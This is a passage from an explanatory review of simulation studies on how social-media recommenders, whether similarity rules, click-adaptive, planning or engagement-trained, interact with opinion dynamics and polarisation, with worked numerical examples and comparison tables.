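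The links in this simulation also don't change once it starts, so it isn't a coevolutionary model. No formula sets a reader's new opinion, but the instructions to the language models describe how a post might strengthen a view, win the reader over or provoke pushback. The results partly reflect those instructions, and it is unclear how closely the models' reactions resemble people's.

### When users pass posts on

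On a real platform, users also decide what can be recommended, because they choose what to post and repost. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, added this step to a model with rewiring. A random user either writes something new or reposts the latest item in their feed. A formula that stands in for the platform's algorithm then determines whether each follower receives the post, based on the distance between the author's opinion and the follower's. Followers who receive it shift their opinion towards or away from the post by a fixed amount, and they are more likely to shift away the further the post is from their opinion.

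Reposting alone could change the outcome. When every post was new, opinions in a population of 1,000 gathered around neutral and the network kept its original structure. When only one post in ten was new, with all other settings unchanged, the population split into two dense groups on opposite sides.

In a second experiment, Oliveira and colleagues started with two communities of 500, one at opinion +1 and the other at −1, joined by only 1% of the links. They turned off rewiring, so nobody could leave, and compared two posting habits. In what they call conflicting posting, people share posts they agree with but also posts far from their own opinion, as users do when they quote an opponent to attack them. In aligned posting, they share only posts within a distance of 1 from their own opinion.

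For example, under both posting habits, a user at +1 passes on a post at +0.5 half the time. A follower at +1 who receives it has a 75% chance of moving towards it, so posts like this gradually moderate the community. Under conflicting posting, the user also always passes on a post at −1, which always pushes the follower away and so keeps him at +1.

Aligned posting ended the division once about three in ten posts were new, provided the delivery formula let enough posts through. Conflicting posting sustained the division. If the formula blocked most posts within and between the communities, either habit left the population polarised. *Segregation Before Polarization* also found that reposting can prevent agreement. In its simulations, populations whose networks separated first almost always came to agree without reposting, but a sizeable share stayed divided with it.

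Oliveira and colleagues also fitted their model to retweets from the Brexit debate and from an Italian debate about vaccines. It reproduced how widely most posts spread, and the simulated opinions formed two peaks in both cases. These results are weak evidence for the mechanism because the model was fitted only to the sizes of the retweet chains. The best fit for Brexit also required 66% of posts to be new, but the maximum consistent with the data was about 27%. Missing retweets may explain the mismatch.

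### The results side by side

| Study | Recommender | Update rule | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Links to people with shared contacts | Reinforcement | Mean distance from neutral | Tight communities and more polarised opinions |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Links to friends of friends | Averaging with a fixed innate opinion | Variance | Rises if people also drop contacts who disagree, but hardly at all in dense networks |
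| Veider and colleagues | Links to friends of friends who agree | Copying | Number and size of groups; balance of opinions | More and smaller groups; opinions closer to an even split |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | Links based on opinions, shared contacts or both | Reinforcement | Standard deviation; mean distance from neutral; components | Two blocs with opinions; one large group and many small ones with shared contacts; least extreme with some mixtures |
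| *Segregation Before Polarization* | Posts based on opinions or shared contacts, which can lead to follows | Bounded confidence | Whether network or opinions separate first | With opinions, the network tends to separate first if influence and rewiring are balanced |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Links or posts, based on shared contacts alone or combined with opinions | A language model chooses the new opinion | Variance; mean distance from neutral | Both rise, variance by 0.05 to 0.12 |
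| Oliveira and colleagues | Posts delivered according to the distance between opinions | Attraction or repulsion | Whether opinions form two peaks | Polarisation persists or ends, depending on what people post |

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome, because a recommender can raise one measure of polarisation while lowering another. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, people without a similarity-based recommender don't become moderate. They all move to the same side and end up with extreme opinions. With the settings used in most of the simulations, a person whose contacts all share her opinion x settles where

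x = 10 × tanh(0.3x)

which is at about 9.95. The standard deviation is then zero, since everyone agrees, but the mean distance from neutral is almost as high as it can be.

Now suppose the recommender creates two equal camps at +x and −x, and a fifth of each person's contacts are in the other camp. Contacts in the other camp cancel some of the influence of those in the same camp, so the 10 in the formula becomes 6 and opinions settle at about ±5.6. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 5.6, which would suggest that the recommender polarised people, but the mean distance from neutral has fallen from 9.95 to 5.6, which would suggest that it made them more moderate. If the remaining links between the camps break, both measures rise to 9.95.

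Fragmentation can also rise while the spread of opinions falls. Two equal camps at +10 and −10 have a standard deviation of 10. If 80% of people are at +10 and the other 20% are at −10 but scattered across many small groups, the standard deviation is 8. The two recommenders in Dantas Franco and colleagues' simulations differed in roughly this way. The one that used shared contacts broke the network into more pieces than the one that used opinions, but produced less polarisation by their measure.

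The strength of the similarity rule can reverse which recommender divides the network more, so testing only one strength could make either recommender look more divisive. With both exponents at about 1, recommending people with similar opinions splits the network in two, while recommending people with shared contacts leaves it in one piece. With both at 3, the opinion-based recommender still produces two pieces, but the contact-based one produces many.

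A small change in homophily can also change the type of fragmentation. When Veider and colleagues let one rewired link in ten go to someone who disagreed, local rewiring mostly left people isolated. Their count of echo chambers includes only groups of two or more, so it excludes these isolated people.

The network's initial structure also matters. In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (2019), Perra and Rocha conclude that filtering may worsen polarisation but that the organisation of social ties is a key factor. Clustering made echo chambers more likely in their models, as it did in Veider and colleagues'. Platform networks are usually much more clustered than the random networks many simulations start from, so those simulations may understate how far friend-of-a-friend suggestions break up a network. But most of the simulated people have few contacts,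 and Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that the effect weakens as people gain more contacts.

The update rule matters for recommenders, as it does for rewiring. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026), Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on the opinion model.

The wider literature has similar problems. *Consensus or conflict?* (2026), a review of experiments and audits as well as simulations, found no consistent relationship between recommenders and polarisation. It also found more evidence about what people see, such as the diversity of viewpoints in their feeds, than about changes in their opinions.

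### Similarity without engagement

In all of these models, the platform's goal is some form of similarity, or at least a fixed function of the distance between opinions. Suggestions may change as opinions and links change, but the formula stays the same throughout the run, and no recommender learns from engagement data. In the simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues and by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, people accept every suggested contact, so there are no refusals to learn from.

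The difference between a fixed similarity rule and an engagement ranker matters most for people whose engagement doesn't match their opinions. Suppose a man with an opinion of +0.8 ignores posts he agrees with but replies angrily to posts at −0.8. A recommender that favours similar opinions would keep showing him posts near +0.8, however often he ignored them. A ranker trained on his replies could learn to show him more posts near −0.8. If his opinion moves away from those posts, both feeds might leave him with extreme opinions, but for different reasons, and a change that helped with one might make the other worse.

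A rule based on opinions also treats two posts the same if they take the same position in different tones. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested how much tone matters by adding a dismissive sentence to a post in favour of remote work. Among simulated readers who disagreed, the average move towards the author fell from 0.23 to 0.06, although the post's position on the scale did not change.

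## What happens when recommendations adapt to a user's clicks?

A recommender that learns from clicks can make a user more extreme even if it has no information about her opinions and she just averages what she reads. In the simplest model, she clicks most on strong articles from one side, so the recommender shows her little else. The effect depends heavily on which articles are available and what people click on, and it can reverse.

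In the models in this section, users' opinions change alongside the recommender's record of their past responses or, in the more abstract versions, its information about their current opinions. These models leave out rewiring.

### One user and one recommender

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a single reader of a news aggregator. Her opinion lies between −1 and +1, but every article is at exactly −1 or +1, so she never sees a moderate one. Each round has three steps.

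1. The recommender shows her an article.
2. She clicks on it with probability ½ + ½ × (her opinion × the article's position). At +0.4, she clicks on 70% of positive articles and 30% of negative ones.
3. Her opinion changes to α × (starting opinion) + β × (current opinion) + γ × (article's position), where the three weights add up to 1.

The recommender first shows one article from each side and then keeps a running click rate for both. With probability 1 − ε, it shows an article from the side with the higher rate, and with probability ε, one from the other side. At ε = 0.05, one article in 20 on average comes from the side with the lower rate. At ε = 0.5, both sides are equally likely.

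Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline is enough to influence the user, so articles affect her opinion whether or not she clicks. Their model gives opposing headlines the same weight as agreeable ones, so any bias in her opinion comes from the selection of articles. They argue that the effect would be stronger if she had to read an article before it influenced her.

Suppose the recommender has locked on to positive articles. The average position of what she sees is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Her opinion stops drifting when

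settled opinion = [α × (starting opinion) + γ × (1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

If the recommender locks on to negative articles, the plus sign becomes a minus. In one of the paper's settings (α = 0.2, β = 0.7, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05), the settled opinion is two thirds of the starting opinion, with 0.3 added if the recommender locks on to positive articles or subtracted if it locks on to negative ones.

| Starting opinion | Random articles | Locked on positive | Locked on negative |
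|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.23 (cannot last) |

The reader who starts at 0.1 ends up further from neutral in either case, and a few early clicks, largely a matter of chance, can decide which side she ends up on. The reader who starts at 0.8 cannot get stuck on the negative side. Even if the recommender kept showing her negative articles, her opinion would stay above zero, so she would still click more often on positive ones and the recommender would eventually switch. With these weights, only people who start within 0.45 of neutral can get stuck on the opposite side, and the simulations match this closely.

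The reader at 0.8 also shows why the comparison with random articles matters. Her opinion rises by only 0.03 with personalised recommendations, but random articles would have lowered it to 0.53. Personalisation therefore makes a difference of 0.3, the same as for the mild reader.

Rossi and colleagues find that opinions become more extreme for most parameter choices, but their formula also gives exceptions. Someone who starts above 0.9 becomes slightly less extreme, because the articles she sees average only 0.9. Someone who starts at 0.3 and whose feed settles on mostly negative articles ends at −0.1, which is on the other side but closer to neutral.

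Extreme opinions also produce more clicks. With random articles, readers click half the time. When the recommender locks on to positive articles, the reader whose opinion started at 0.1 clicks on 66.5% of articles and the one who started at 0.8 clicks on 87.5%. The recommender isn't designed to make opinions extreme, and it doesn't reliably find the side that gets the most clicks. If it locks the reader who started at 0.1 on to negative articles, she clicks only 60.5% of the time, but by then her opinion has moved and positive articles would get even fewer clicks.

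### Randomness as a brake

The platform can weaken the loop by raising ε, which means exploring more. This also costs clicks. For a reader who starts at exactly zero, the shift in opinion is proportional to 1 − 2ε, whereas the gain in clicks over random articles is proportional to its square. With the weights above:

| ε | Shift in opinion | Extra clicks per 100 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 13.5 |
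| 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the shift by 44% but also cuts the extra clicks by 69%, so a platform paid by the click has little reason to do it.

The reader's attachment to her starting opinion also limits how far she drifts. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simplified version of the loop without this attachment. If that version also has no randomness, everyone who starts on one side of the midpoint drifts all the way to that end of the scale, however close to the midpoint they began.

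Exploration may lose fewer clicks in practice than in these models. Random articles lose clicks in the models partly because a reader's interest in an article depends only on her opinion on one issue. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that a recommender could instead recommend posts that offer a different viewpoint but match the user's other interests. That requires a ranker with more information than two click rates.

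### More users and more kinds of post

In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader averages what she reads, so she can become extreme only if the articles are. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, vary the choice of posts. They simulate 500 users of a video feed like TikTok's, with between 2 and 21 stances spaced evenly from −1 to +1. Users can like a post, dislike it or do neither, and are most likely to like posts near their own opinion. Users watch a post for longer if it is on their side, especially if both are far from neutral. The longer they watch, the further their opinion moves towards the post's.

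For each user, the recommender scores every stance using the user's past likes and viewing time and the stance's share of everyone's recent likes. Including everyone's likes lets a post go viral. The recommender then draws a post at random, with probability proportional to exp(s × score), which is called softmax selection. If two stances score 0.9 and 0.5, the higher-scoring one is about twice as likely to appear at s = 2, 16 times at s = 7 and more than 1,300 times at s = 18. A low s therefore increases exploration, as a high ε does, but this exploration favours stances that already score fairly well.

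With s = 7 and half the weight on virality, the number of stances changes the result completely.

- With two stances, at −1 and +1, the population becomes highly polarised, as Rossi and colleagues' model would suggest. Likes and viewing time both exceed 90% of the maximum.
- With three to nine, polarisation falls. One post goes viral and draws opinions towards it, most effectively when the number of stances is odd and one of them is exactly neutral.
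- With 11 or more, opinions barely move, because the recommender can find something close to what each user already thinks.

When there are so few stances that the only positive post is at +1, a user at 0.4 watches most of it and moves to almost 0.9 in a single step. With 21 stances, there is a post at exactly 0.4, which she is very likely to like and which doesn't change her opinion. Davidson and Ye make their users very easy to influence. With less susceptible users, the effects are much smaller but follow the same pattern.

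But variety doesn't always prevent polarisation. When Davidson and Ye raised s in a separate test with 21 stances, populations that started out moderate became more polarised. Above s = 16, the average distance from the mean opinion grew by about a third. Populations that were already divided moved closer together. Opinions also spread apart with 11 stances when the recommender put most of the weight on each user's own history. The viewing-time rule probably explains this, since a stronger post from the user's own side holds her attention longer than one that matches her opinion.

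The moderating effect of viral posts also depends on the assumption that the recommender counts likes from the whole population. A post near neutral therefore has the widest appeal, and in almost every setting only one post can go viral at a time. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that a recommender that grouped similar users might produce a different viral post in each camp. Viral posts would then no longer draw everyone toward the same opinion.

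### Recommenders that plan ahead

All the recommenders described so far show what has worked best, without accounting for how their choices change the user. A planning recommender also accounts for how today's post will affect later clicks, so it can get more clicks by making users easier to please.

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, compare a short-sighted recommender with one that plans ahead. Their users follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which combines averaging with a fixed starting opinion, as Bhalla and colleagues' model does. The recommender acts as one more contact and shows everybody the same item. Engagement is higher the closer the item is to users' opinions. The short-sighted version always shows the current average opinion. The planning version uses an exact model of how opinions evolve and optimises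 over the next 50 steps.

In 1,000 simulations of 20 users, the recommender that planned ahead always got slightly more engagement than the one that didn't, and the two shifted opinions by similar amounts. In the sparsest networks, the average shift was 0.5%, but the largest shift for any one user exceeded 90% with both recommenders. A recommender can therefore change some users' opinions a great deal even if it doesn't plan ahead.

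Planning made a large difference when one user was both radical and completely stubborn. Sprenger and colleagues set this user's opinion at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and included five flexible users with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 who paid no attention to the stubborn user. The planning recommender reduced the final mismatch between users and content by 57% compared with the short-sighted one, but shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average.

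To see why, take a simpler case in which the five flexible users are all at 0.7. The best single item is at 0.58, and the squared distances between it and the six users add up to 0.41. If the recommender first draws the five down to 0.3, the best item is at 0.25 and the total is only 0.08. Because the radical won't move, the recommender can make one item suit the whole group better by bringing the others closer to him.

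The planner in this comparison has perfect knowledge of the network, which no platform has, and Sprenger and colleagues doubt that the planner's gains are achievable in practice. As in other averaging models, nobody's opinion can move outside the range of initial opinions.

A planner that seems successful can also fail when judged by what users originally wanted. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. It scored the recommendations against three sets of preferences: those users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

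| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty for shifting preferences | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| After using the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored very well when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but badly by the other two standards. The penalty lowered its score on the first standard by about 30%. A platform that measured only current engagement would see that drop but not the benefit.

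Planning can fail in a more basic way if the platform rewards engagement too heavily. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a platform that rewards engagement but penalises extreme opinions, large shifts in opinion and very strong recommendations. For one user with opinion x who would otherwise be neutral, and a recommendation at position u, the cost the platform tries to minimise at each moment is

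p × x² − e × x × u + c × u²

where e is the reward for engagement, p combines the two penalties on opinions, and c is the penalty on strong recommendations. For any given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = ex/(2c). Substituting it leaves

(p − e²/(4c)) × x²

If p = 2, c = 1 and e = 2, the bracket is +1, so the cost rises as the user moves away from neutral in either direction. If e doubles to 4, the bracket is −2 and the cost falls instead. The platform still penalises extreme opinions, but engagement now outweighs the penalty.

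Mariano and Frasca derive a similar condition for many connected users and several topics, under which the optimal plan keeps opinions stable. In one of their examples where the condition fails, an optimal plan exists but opinions grow without limit. In another, the platform can get ever closer to the best possible score, but no plan achieves it.

A longer version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. The penalty does not apply when an extreme user sees equally extreme posts, so it does not guard against that outcome. In the example with e = 4, the bracket stays negative however large the penalty is.

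These results are better read as warnings about how to set objectives than as forecasts. The model sets no maximum for opinions or recommendations, and it assumes the platform can observe every opinion directly. Recommenders that plan are also rare. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, the main technique for training them, as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Rossi and colleagues' result is closer to current practice because it doesn't require planning.

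### Do people click only on what they agree with?

"People click on what they agree with" can mean at least two things. Under Rossi and colleagues' rule, people click most on the strongest statements from their own side. Under a nearness rule, they click most on posts that match their own position. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, use both, with the probability of a click under the nearness rule equal to ½ + ½ × exp(−4 × distance²). For a reader at +0.2, the two rules give these chances of a click:

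| Post's position | Strong posts from own side | Nearness |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 60% | 54% |
| +0.2 | 52% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 93% |
| −1 | 40% | 50% |

For a user whose opinion is +0.2, a recommender that maximises clicks would show posts at +1 if clicks depend on her opinion multiplied by the post's position, and posts at +0.2 if they depend on how near the two are. If she averages what she reads, the posts at +1 make her more extreme and those at +0.2 leave her opinion unchanged. The choice of rule also helps explain why the planning models differ. Sprenger and colleagues measure engagement by nearness, so their planner increases engagement by bringing users' opinions closer together. Mariano and Frasca, like Rossi and colleagues, multiply opinion by position, so an extreme user produces more engagement than a moderate one.

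Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated 15 connected users, eight of whom clicked on extreme posts and seven on posts close to their own opinions. They compared a recommender that could show posts at any position and had a penalty for polarisation with Rossi and colleagues' older one, which can only show posts at −1 or +1. The older recommender produced more polarisation and fewer clicks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the older design was never meant to limit polarisation, but it shows that extreme posts are not always the best way to get clicks. Increasing the penalty reduced polarisation with little loss of engagement, since about half the users would click on moderate posts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues would expect a larger loss if everyone preferred extreme posts.

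Neither rule allows for people who click on posts they oppose, though De Pasquale and colleagues note that this happens. If Rossi and colleagues' click rule is reversed, the reader who starts at 0.8 clicks mostly on negative articles, so the recommender shows her those. Her opinion then falls to 0.23, unless reading them pushes it the other way.

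## How does a ranker trained on engagement differ from a similarity rule?

A similarity rule favours similar opinions or shared contacts whatever users do. A learned ranker orders posts using a model trained on users' past engagement. It favours like-minded posts only if they get more of the kind of engagement it predicts and its data distinguish them from other posts. Otherwise, the ranker and the similarity rule can order the same posts very differently.

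Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) give an especially simple similarity rule in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*. One version of their recommender connects two users whenever their opinions differ by less than a threshold, and all users then move to the average opinion of the people they are connected to. Chen, Dai and colleagues note that this is in effect the Hegselmann–Krause model, a standard bounded-confidence model. The recommender doesn't use clicks, and the mathematics is the same whether the platform hides distant opinions or people ignore them.

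A learned ranker differs from such a rule in five ways.

| | Similarity rule | Learned ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Similar opinions or shared contacts | Whichever actions the platform wants to predict |
| Inputs | Opinions or links | Records of behaviour and features of posts and authors |
| Other users | Matter only through their opinions or links | Their clicks and shares can change everyone's ranking |
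| Training data | None | Responses to posts that earlier versions of the ranker selected |
| Change over time | The formula stays the same | Retraining can change how the ranker scores posts |

### Three posts, three rankings

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranker's training target matters. A user with an opinion of 0.2 can see three posts: a calm one from an ally (A), a hostile one from an ally (B) and a hostile one from an opponent (C). She reads 20% of calm posts and 60% of hostile ones. She shares a post she has read with probability exp(−distance/0.2), where distance is the gap between her opinion and the post's. She replies to half of the opponent's posts that she reads and to none of her allies'.

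| Post | Position | Distance | Chance of reading | Chance of sharing once read | Expected shares | Expected shares plus replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calm ally | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| B: hostile ally | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| C: hostile opponent | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.311 |

- A similarity rule ranks them A, B, C.
- A ranker that predicts shares ranks them B, A, C.
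- A ranker that predicts shares and replies, with equal weight, ranks them C, B, A.

The effect on her opinion depends on both the ranking and whether what she reads attracts or repels her. Suppose she reads C and her opinion changes by a tenth of the distance between them. Under attraction it moves to 0.12, closer to neutral, and under repulsion to 0.28. The feed that differs most from a similarity rule could therefore make her more moderate or more extreme.

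### What the ranker predicts

A learned ranker reproduces a similarity rule exactly if the action it predicts becomes less likely with distance and nothing else affects that action. For example, if the user read calm and hostile posts equally often, the ranker that predicts shares would also put the posts in the order A, B, C. After reading both A and B, she is about 2.1 times as likely to share A. B therefore ranks above A only if hostility multiplies her chance of reading a post by more than about 2.1, and in the example it triples that chance.

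Replies change the order more because people also reply to posts they disagree with, but the result depends on how much weight the platform gives replies. C overtakes A once a reply counts for about half as much as a share, and overtakes B at about 0.7 of a share. At 0.3, the order is still B, A, C.

Real engagement seems to depend on more than agreement. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement-based feeds amplified contentious content in a field experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Such content can come from either side, so this finding doesn't establish whether the feeds favoured hostile posts from users' allies or from their opponents.

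### What information the ranker uses

The similarity rules in most models use people's exact opinions. A platform can at most infer opinions from behaviour, but a recommender can pick up political differences without anyone labelling them.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, studied the accounts that X suggests following. A browser plug-in collected more than 2.5 million of these suggestions from 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024. X's software represents each account as a point in a space with many dimensions, called an embedding, and chooses suggestions based on the points' positions. The researchers had no access to this embedding, so they calculated a 256-dimensional one that best reproduced the suggestions and follows they had observed.

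One direction in this space put users in almost the same order as a left–right scale, with a correlation of 0.887. The best directions for age and gender had correlations of 0.562 and 0.384. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then removed the left–right information from the embedding and generated new suggestions. The political spread of the suggested accounts rose by about half a standard deviation, while the topics those accounts posted about barely changed. In this test, the political information made the suggestions more like-minded but not much more relevant.

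The study has two main limitations. The reconstructed embedding was only moderately good at predicting suggestions it had not been fitted to, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The left–right scores were also based on which politicians people follow, and follows were one of the main inputs to the embedding, which probably raised the correlation. The study is therefore better evidence that follows reveal political positions than of how X's actual software works. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) also found in a partly synthetic experiment that recommenders can map users' ideology from minimal data that platforms commonly hold.

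Political information helps a ranker predict its target, which doesn't always mean favouring similar people. If the target is shares, the ranker can use a user's political position to select posts by the user's allies. If the target includes angry replies, it can use the same position to select posts by opponents.

Without such information, a ranker may be unable to favour either side. In the three-post example, a ranker whose only input is a post's tone has to give B and C the same score, so it can fill the feed with hostile posts but can't select the ones the user agrees with.

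### What other people engage with

When a platform recommends by similarity of opinion, a third person's like has no direct effect on what it recommends. Engagement rankers usually count other people's responses, so a few active users can change what everyone else sees, and whether this divides people depends on who those users are.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this with a popularity ranking. The model includes no trained predictor, but its ranking responds to users' behaviour and so isolates the effect of popularity. People's views lie on a line and are most common near the middle, where the truth also lies. News articles have a similar distribution. Users arrive one after another.

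1. The platform lists the articles in order of popularity.
2. The user can tell which side each article is on, but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on articles near the top.
3. After clicking, the user may "highlight" the article, which means liking or sharing it. Users do this only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do it more often.
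4. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η. The platform chooses η, the weight on likes and shares.

In the simplest version of the formula, someone whose view is half a standard deviation from the middle has a 12% chance of highlighting any articles, while someone two standard deviations away has an 86% chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people who click on a moderate article highlight it, compared with 25% for an extreme one. If η = 0, each click adds 1 to the popularity of either article. If η = 100, each click adds an average of 6 to the moderate article's popularity and 26 to the extreme one's. The extreme article moves up the list, so more people click on it, and some of them highlight it too.

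In a simulation, Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100. Polarisation, measured as the gap between the articles that the two sides click on, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Misinformation, measured as the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement would choose a high η.

The result reverses if people with extreme views are no more active than moderates. Most highlights then come from moderates, because most people are moderate, so a higher η moves moderate articles up the list. Polarisation and misinformation both fall, and engagement still rises. This helps explain why Davidson and Ye, whose simulated users all follow the same rule for likes, found that viral posts could draw opinions together.

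Germano and colleagues think the polarising version fits political news better. They cite data on more than 10 million US Facebook users, in which people with strong leanings did a disproportionate share of the sharing of political and other serious news, but not of sport and entertainment. An engagement ranker might therefore polarise what people read about politics but have the opposite effect for other topics.

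The ranking comes closer to a similarity rule if it discounts engagement from the other side. Germano and colleagues set the size of this discount with a parameter, λ. Everyone sees the same list at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 each side sees a list based only on its own clicks and highlights. Raising λ increases polarisation whether or not extreme users are more active, because each side clicks more on its own articles. Raising λ has little effect on misinformation.

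In all these results, "polarisation" refers to what people click on. The model doesn't include how people change their minds, but Germano and colleagues argue that the measure is still informative as long as people's opinions shift towards what they read. If some people's opinions shift away from opposing articles instead, a wider gap in reading could accompany a narrower gap in opinions.

They also looked for the effect in surveys from around January 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy, compared with people who didn't use the internet to form political opinions, those who did became about five percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate categories, and their affective polarisation rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the US, Facebook users became more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, by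 about a sixth of a standard deviation relative to users of other social media.

These comparisons fit the model but don't isolate η. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so internet use was used as a proxy. The 2018 update also made feeds more personalised, which corresponds to a higher λ. Italy also held an election that March, but excluding the months before it made the estimates, if anything, larger.

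### Data from the ranker's own choices

A learned ranker needs records of how people responded to posts, but people can respond only to posts they have seen. After the first round of training, much of the ranker's new training data comes from posts it selected for them.

The simulation in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) first shows users 140 random articles, ten on each topic, and trains a recommender on their clicks. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each article a short list of numbers and predicts clicks from how well the two lists match. Then, in each of 40,000 rounds, one random user receives five recommended articles. After every 200 rounds, the recommender trains again on all the clicks so far. Each retraining therefore adds responses to up to 1,000 recommendations, none of which were randomly sampled.

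Reading a recommended article also makes the simulated user more likely to click on articles with the same topic and political position later. A click may therefore reflect either a preference she had from the start or one that earlier recommendations strengthened, and the click data look the same in both cases.

A user can appear to prefer one author only because her feed has shown her more of that author's posts. Suppose she would share 20% of the posts by either of two authors, but her feed has shown her ten posts by the first and two by the second. On average, she would have shared two posts by the first author and 0.4 by the second. If the ranker uses the number of past shares, the first author looks five times as appealing. If it uses shares per post shown, the two look the same on average, although two posts are too few for a reliable estimate.

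A ranker trained on engagement tends to imitate homophily when the early feed consists mainly of allies, for example because the user first followed friends who agree with her. The ranker then has plenty of evidence about allies and hardly any about other people. If the early feed is full of arguments and replies count as engagement, it can favour opponents instead. Showing some posts at random, as in the model by Rossi and colleagues, provides evidence about posts that the ranker would otherwise leave out.

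### What retraining changes

A similarity rule that uses current opinions responds as soon as someone changes their mind, whereas a learned ranker responds only once the person's behaviour changes and it receives the new data. If the user in the three-post example moves from 0.2 to −0.1, a similarity rule immediately favours posts near −0.1. A ranker that relies on her past shares keeps favouring authors near 0.2 until she has shared enough posts by other authors, which may take a while if her feed rarely includes them.

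Retraining can also change which kinds of post do well even when nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose the user grows tired of hostility and reads 40% of hostile posts instead of 60%. B's expected shares fall from 0.221 to 0.147, just below A's 0.156. After retraining, a ranker that predicts shares would switch to the similarity rule's order of A, B, C, so the same ranker can match that rule in one period and not in another. A ranker that also counts replies would still put C first, at 0.207, followed by A and B.

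### A learned ranker in a model of French Twitter

Few models combine a trained ranker with changing opinions and changing links. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024) present one in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* and conclude that recommenders designed solely to maximise engagement "necessarily lead to a polarization of the opinion landscape". The 2023 preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, describes the simulation in detail, with each step representing one day.

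1. Users publish posts and pass on some of the posts they read the day before.
2. For each user, the ranker orders posts from followed accounts by the probability that the user will share them. It uses XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.
3. Users read some of the posts and are more likely to stop at negative ones. The chance of sharing a post they have read falls with the distance between their opinion and the author's.
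4. Users who share a post change their opinion by a fraction of that distance. Reading without sharing has no effect on opinions.
5. Users unfollow accounts with which they have built up too much disagreement, and follow a random friend of a friend instead.

The unfollowing rule keeps a running score for each followed account. Each day, it adds the distance between the two opinions for every post read, then multiplies the total by 0.9, so older disagreements count less. In the runs on a random network, the user unfollows an account when its score passes 0.5. If the user in the three-post example read one post a day from each author and kept her opinion, she would unfollow C's author on the first day and B's on the fourth. She would never unfollow A's author, because the score for that account would level off at 0.45.

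Chavalarias and colleagues estimated most of the other settings from French political tweets in autumn 2021. They placed each user on a scale based on whom that user retweeted, and found that the chance of retweeting a post falls roughly exponentially with distance. The formula in step 4 fitted changes in opinion better than other simple formulas. After 30 simulated days, more than three quarters of users were within 0.05 of their estimated real position.

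This connection to data is far closer than in most opinion models. But the close fit is stronger evidence about sharing than about beliefs, because the positions come from retweets and only retweets change them in the simulation. If a feed showed someone more posts from one camp and she retweeted some of them, her measured opinion could move even if she had not changed her mind.

They compared three versions of the ranker with a chronological feed. All three predicted shares, but from different inputs.

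- The sentiment version used whether a post was negative and how much negative content the user had shared before.
- The popularity version used how often people shared the author's posts, how often they had shared this one, and how often the user had shared posts by this author.
- The combined version used all of these.

They then simulated the real network of retweets and quotes for one month and a random network of 25,000 users for two months. To measure how fragmented opinion was, they divided the simulated retweet network into clusters and checked how similar opinions were within each cluster and how far apart the clusters were. They also measured modularity, which is high when links are concentrated inside clusters.

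| Outcome, compared with the chronological feed | Real network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion fragmentation, sentiment version | Same | Higher |
| Opinion fragmentation, popularity and combined versions | Higher | Higher |
| Modularity | Same for all versions | Higher for all versions |
| Exposure to negative posts | Higher for all versions | Higher for all versions |

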